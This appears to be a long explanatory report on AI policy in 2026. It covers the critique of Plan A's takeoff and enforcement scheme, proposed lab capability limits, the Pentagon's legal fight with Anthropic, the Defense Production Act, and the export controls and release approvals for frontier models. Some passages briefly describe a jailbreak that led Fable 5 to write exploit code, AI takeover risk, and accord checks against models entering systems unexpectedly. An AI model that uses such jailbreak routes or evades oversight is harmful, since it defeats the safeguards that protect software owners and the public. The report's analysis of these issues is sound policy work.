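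Kokotajlo has accepted part of the political criticism. He told Lawfare that he now regrets a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. His team published proposals for domestic rules in August, according to Timewell, and he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

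### Would anyone enforce it?

Plan A limits software but lets compute grow. It argues that large models whose reasoning people can read are safer than small, efficient ones that nobody understands. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this creates the conditions for a much faster takeoff if the deal fails.

Suppose that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion *k* times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of *C*, then:

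speedup = *k*^(log₁₀ *C*)

Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that *k* is about 5. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a figure of about 3. Compute in the scenario grows roughly a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and a hundredfold again by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take:

| Year the deal fails | Growth in compute since 2030 | Duration if *k* = 3 | Duration if *k* = 5 |
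|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 6 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4 to 5 days | about 14 hours |

The lower estimate helps less than one might hope. No legislature or court could do much in six weeks, let alone in five days.

The proposed deal would make the new data centres easy to destroy. America would build its own in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could quickly seize or wreck them. Either government could also trigger kill switches in the other's machines. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the compute they had added and return to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and argues that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres, which would be far more likely to start a world war.

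Davidson doubts that inspectors could always detect cheating within hours, or that the other side could destroy everything before the cheater defended it, but he worries most about whether leaders would choose to destroy it. If America cheated, China could destroy American data centres, but it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that America could use to rebuild, which by then would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. China could instead keep its machines and join the race. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage a government from punishing the cheat.

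The threat would therefore be credible only while both governments remained convinced that a fast takeoff could kill everyone. Davidson points out that presidents change. A deal that began around 2030 would have to survive the American inaugurations of 2033 and 2037. One American president concluded the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, and the next withdrew from it in 2018. Davidson suggests letting a highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without human approval. A leader's hesitation would then no longer matter, but an AI would have the power to wreck two economies.

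He also worries that China would be much closer to winning a new race than it is today, because it would know all the published methods. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. But he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of this dictatorship. He would start by freezing the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had.

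Other critics object to publishing the research at all. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one argued that governments should restrict what researchers may share, because somebody might find an algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres no longer mattered. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it secretly. Secrecy would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but also concentrate it among the people with the most power to abuse it.

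### Limits agreed by the labs

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Such an agreement would not have to wait for a treaty. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested basing the limits on Jakub Pachocki's measure, which is how well a model predicts text.

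On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work together, but he objected to a limit based on prediction alone. He said it would encourage a switch to reinforcement learning, miss much of what makes a model capable, and be easy for labs to game. Such a limit would not have registered the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which is equivalent to about 19 months of progress at the recent rate.

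A better measure would not settle who sets the limit. Every lab would prefer a limit that allowed its own next model and blocked its rivals'. Outsiders would depend on the labs for evidence because the labs know most about their unreleased systems, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of what it had seen. Competitors that agreed to hold back their products might also need protection from antitrust law, which only a government could give.

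Enforcement is harder still, because no lab can make another stop training. Cloud and chip suppliers could cut off a lab that broke the agreement, but several of them own part of a lab or build their own models. The American government could make the limits binding, in which case the president and a few officials would decide when each company could move on. Even then, the limits would not bind Chinese labs. If Chinese open-weight models kept following the frontier as closely as they did in early 2026, they might reach a limit within half a year of American labs stopping there.

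## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

A government that wants control of a lab without owning it can start with contracts and compulsory orders. In the last week of February 2026, the Pentagon demanded a contract with Anthropic that would let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, and threatened a compulsory order. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

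### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

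In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.)

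An overseas military operation made the disagreement worse. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in the operation while talking to another military supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. But officials said the episode made them doubt they could rely on Claude in combat.

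Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

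Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement, giving the Pentagon another supplier. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked, though he had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's deal. Either the safeguard was real and the Pentagon could accept some limits from a supplier, or OpenAI had agreed to roughly what Anthropic had refused.

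Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close", but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### What the designation does

The Pentagon used two laws at once, and they differ in ways that later decided the court cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
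|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the supplier loses | Work involving sensitive national security systems | The agency's technology contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
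| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Struck down | Upheld; rehearing requested |

Under either law, Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to hear from the supplier first, unless an urgent security need justifies acting at once, which Hegseth said was the case.

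The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Neither law stops a contractor from using Claude for unrelated customers, although Hegseth's post had said otherwise. In practice, the two kinds of work are hard to separate. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether the rule covers a contractor's accounting software if Claude runs inside it, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

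### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon could keep excluding it.

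On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The government later gave up that argument, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation.

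On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, including in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train its contract terms into a future model.

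Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her worry seems well founded because, according to the National Law Review, the ruling could also apply to a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

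The judges could disagree about section 4713 without contradicting Lin, because the two laws use different words, but they did contradict her about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority ruled out Anthropic's speech as the cause because the company had argued for AI safety for years without being punished, and had even won a contract. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk, so the limits could not be the cause either. What changed in February was that Anthropic refused a direct demand and did so in public, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

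Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling on the supply chain label, arguing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

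### Whose decision should it be?

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and that nobody elected Amodei. It also argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to its limits. In a fast-moving attack, waiting for permission could lead to deaths. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a government might have to consult a dozen companies before acting.

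Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without supervision, and that a manufacturer is well placed to know this. It objected to surveillance because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would protect them less than it once did. Anthropic said it accepted that the government makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

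Normally both sides can have what they want, because the government can refuse to buy a product with conditions and a company can refuse to sell one without them. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The principles conflict when the government cannot replace a product quickly, or when it uses other powers to punish the refusal. Security arguments about unpredictable AI do not resolve this conflict, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect.

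Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, blamed the dispute largely on Congress's failure to do so. Such laws would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from, and would give suppliers less reason to write their own rules.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

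The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles are still in use.

| Title | What the president can do | What it could mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods, services and facilities | The government gets priority access to a model, and perhaps sets the terms of use or redirects compute |
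| III | Buy goods, commit to future purchases and finance production | The government pays for chips, power or data centres |
| VII | Demand information and arrange voluntary agreements between companies | The company reports on its training runs and safety tests, or joins a common plan |

Hegseth's threat almost certainly referred to Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's power to have its orders filled first is well established, but only gets it the same product sooner. The powers to impose contracts and allocate resources go much further, and courts have rarely tested them. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the act to shut down five labs' projects, which would stretch the law considerably.

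If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two contractual limits, it could have argued that only the terms had changed, not the model, and the law lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could have replied that an unrestricted Claude would be a new product, since it sells one to nobody, and that the regulations normally let a company reject orders for things it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.

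An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts might also treat training choices as speech. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one judge refused to order it because Congress had never granted that power. The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger basis than the FBI had, but it does not clearly cover products a company has never made. Retraining would also require Anthropic's researchers to do the work well.

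Disobeying a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and go to court within days to block the order. The threat can therefore work even if the order would later fail in court. It was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's other threat, because one implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the other that it was a danger to it.

Title III provides funding and cannot force a lab to do anything. Title VII is more intrusive. President Biden used its information powers in an order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on training and safety tests. In June 2026 Trump used Title VII's provision for voluntary agreements to bring arms manufacturers together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims, so a president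 could in principle use the same provision to protect labs that agreed to slow down.

The Defense Production Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. But Trump invoked Title III on 22 October to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). This suggests that Congress had extended the law, and past extensions have covered Titles I and III together. However, a presidential memorandum does not prove that Congress extended the law or show whether it changed the powers in Title I.

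Other emergency powers are less suited to controlling an AI company. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could hurt a lab's investors and overseas sales, but it would not let him direct its research. He also cannot simply seize a company, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. Export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026, do not require an emergency.

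### Who could do without whom

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualised revenue at the end of March. The threat to its business with other customers was far more serious, but Lin's injunction removed much of that threat within a month. Investors were not deterred, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

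The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic, but not immediately. It gave itself six months to remove Claude. At a progress multiplier of 10, that would mean relying on a company it called a security threat through five years' worth of AI progress. The government also wanted Anthropic's next model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Claude Mythos by April, according to news reports cited by the California district court.

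Anthropic's refusal was weak because it could keep only Anthropic's own model out of autonomous weapons, and other labs were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By then other leading labs had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too, according to Rozenshtein. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but OpenAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

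A refusal would be more effective if the leading labs made it together, or if one lab were so far ahead that no rival could replace it. The second case is more likely in a takeoff, but a government with no alternative supplier would also have much more reason to use Title I.

The courts acted quickly by their own standards. Lin suspended the main orders 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which would equal nine months of AI progress at a multiplier of 10. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government almost seven months after the designation, which would equal more than five and a half years of progress at that pace. Neither decision depended on whether the uses Anthropic had refused were lawful, so the Pentagon remained free to seek them from someone else.

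## How the White House gained a say over model releases in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use Claude. When the dispute began, no federal official decided when an American lab could offer a new model to the public. By July 2026, OpenAI was holding back a finished model until the administration agreed to a general release. Congress had passed no law requiring this. The change came through an executive order that ruled out licensing, a letter imposing export controls on one company, and private talks between officials and executives.

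| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it | None; the company's own decision |
| May | Google and Microsoft agree to give the government access to their models | Voluntary |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on advanced AI | Binds agencies, not companies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding, with criminal penalties |
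| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers | A government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the export controls | It may reimpose them |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | A reported "green light" |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish a framework for new models | Voluntary and unpublished |
| Late September | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls | Voluntary |
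| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and makes recommendations |

### From Mythos to the June order

Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in software better than almost any human expert. That skill can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

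Officials began drafting an order on testing such models, and some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. The White House shelved a draft in May. Tech Policy Press reported that even that draft ruled out compulsory licensing. The same month, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

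Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

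The 30 days were a concession to the industry, since officials had reportedly first wanted 90. But the public might have to wait longer than 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify when anyone else should get the model. A developer and the government could in principle restrict the model indefinitely to partners they choose.

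The White House denied at the time that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### How a rule about foreigners took the models offline for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend important software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

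On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

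Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Many of them also reached its models through other companies' products, so a request from an office in Texas might come from a British engineer or an automated program. Anthropic could be sure of keeping foreigners out only by blocking Americans too, so it disabled both models that evening and left its older models online.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described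 the evidence only verbally.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers and shareholders, found the jailbreak. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

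The government's general worry was more reasonable than its evidence. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the hacking ability of Mythos, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But a ban based on nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

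### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. His letter was the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce gave no public notice and held no hearing or comment period.

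The letter cited two legal provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, although Lutnick applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

Both provisions leave open whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably doesn't qualify. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department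 has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign lab copy a model's abilities through distillation, a danger Anthropic itself has warned about. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably should not count as a controlled release just because a lab could use them for distillation. Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

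Commerce had a much stronger case on Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since access to weights probably is a release. This matters more for a takeoff than the treatment of customers, because controls on public releases still let a lab use its best model internally to develop the next one. A control on foreign staff could interrupt that research, and it is the part of the order a court would be most likely to uphold.

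The administration had also made its own legal task harder in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. When Lutnick needed a similar power a year later, he had to find another legal basis for it. On 18 June, members of the House questioned this new use of export law in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule.

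### The terms of Anthropic's return

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day. At a progress multiplier of 10, those 18 days would contain six months of AI progress.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter does not define a breach, and it gives Anthropic no right to advance notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick had sent the 12 June letter to Dario Amodei but addressed this one to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Spencer Fane takes that as a sign that the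 two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations.

Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. These steps were only partly concessions, because the company had been letting the government test models for nearly two years and wanted common standards for judging jailbreaks. But early access had been voluntary for developers on 2 June, and by the end of the month Anthropic was offering it to a department that could take its models offline again.

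Amodei's relations with the administration were already bad, and he may have been less able to refuse than other executives. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a product that officials could switch off.

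### OpenAI waits for a green light

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the limit was meant to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

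OpenAI complied. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

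OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days, not much less than Anthropic's 18, though no official had ordered it. It is hard to know how much the threat of an order mattered, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused a request but also had its own reasons to cooperate. On the day Trump signed the June order, the company published proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions alone.

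### Is this licensing?

Critics call the result de facto licensing, a process that is voluntary on paper but in which companies wait for government approval before releasing a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it, and that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other lab.

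The critics include Dean Ball, who served briefly in Trump's administration. He could not tell whether the June letter was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of security policy, but called it "simply cartoonish". He asked how a government willing to sell advanced chips to China could keep the best American models from Britain. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports both men's comments. Ball also guessed that some people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow development.

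The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic. He said that a company that describes its product as a weapon in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Writing before the export controls, a contributor to Just Security warned that a system based on private deals could benefit the largest labs because, unlike smaller competitors, they have the access to influence it.

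A licensing system normally includes a requirement to get permission before acting and a penalty for going ahead without it. Lutnick's June 12 letter included both. The request to OpenAI included neither in writing, but officials had shown two weeks earlier that they could act against a lab within hours. It is therefore uncertain whether a company can refuse such a request, and OpenAI did not try. The term "de facto licensing" describes the administration's bargaining power well but the law less well, since a judge might decide that Commerce never had the authority it used.

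The strongest argument for the administration is that somebody needs to be able to stop a dangerous release quickly, and Congress had not clearly given anyone that power. The main critics largely accept this. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the administration disclosed its reasons and both the courts and Congress could reverse the decision. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in 2026, are early attempts at such rules.

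Much of the present system is secret. The order requires the hacking tests to be classified, which is easy to defend because publishing them would help attackers and let labs train for the test. Withholding the voluntary framework is harder to justify. Officials reportedly completed it in early August, around the 1 August deadline that Morrison Foerster calculated from the June order, and decided not to publish it. Several senators asked for details. The administration has also not explained how it chooses trusted partners, which would matter greatly if it favoured a political ally. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are undisclosed too. Without this information, a lab cannot easily show that officials have treated it worse than a competitor.

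### The September accord

In late September, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced a safety accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, appoint an independent committee to oversee that team, and use independent auditors. Trump described the accord as morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the commitments legally binding.

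Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

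The June order is mostly about people using AI to hack, while the accord also covers models that misbehave on their own. But the companies hire the auditors, and a committee of each company's own directors does the final review. At Meta and SpaceX, those directors owe their seats to Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. A critical report could embarrass either man, but he could replace the committee's members. An auditor who reported to the government would be a stronger check on the companies, but would also give the president more information and influence.

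### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs from the reported charter: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

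Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and wrote the memo that called the company a risk. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside. Sacks has accused Anthropic of scaring people to win favourable regulation.

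The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The work could continue for longer or pass to a government agency. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the risks of AI and the dangers of too much regulation. The task force will also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. At a progress multiplier of 10, AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in those 120 days.

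Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton said that the risk of America not being first was high, and that he expected rules to emerge from dialogue. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that the plan would produce lasting protections, and Trahan complained that it lacked authority from Congress.

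The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. Its stated purpose is to prevent misuse of AI and protect American technology, so it does not give the government a new power to approve models, though it brings prosecutors into closer contact with the officials who negotiate with the labs.

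### Did events matter more than the people in office?

The administration had promised to remove restrictions on AI, but the president signed the June order within about two months of the Mythos announcement. He was soon overseeing a more intrusive system than the one he had abolished by repealing Biden's order. This suggests that a candidate's views on regulation are a poor guide to what he will do once officials tell him that a model can break into the country's computers. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which it had no reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar steps against Mythos.

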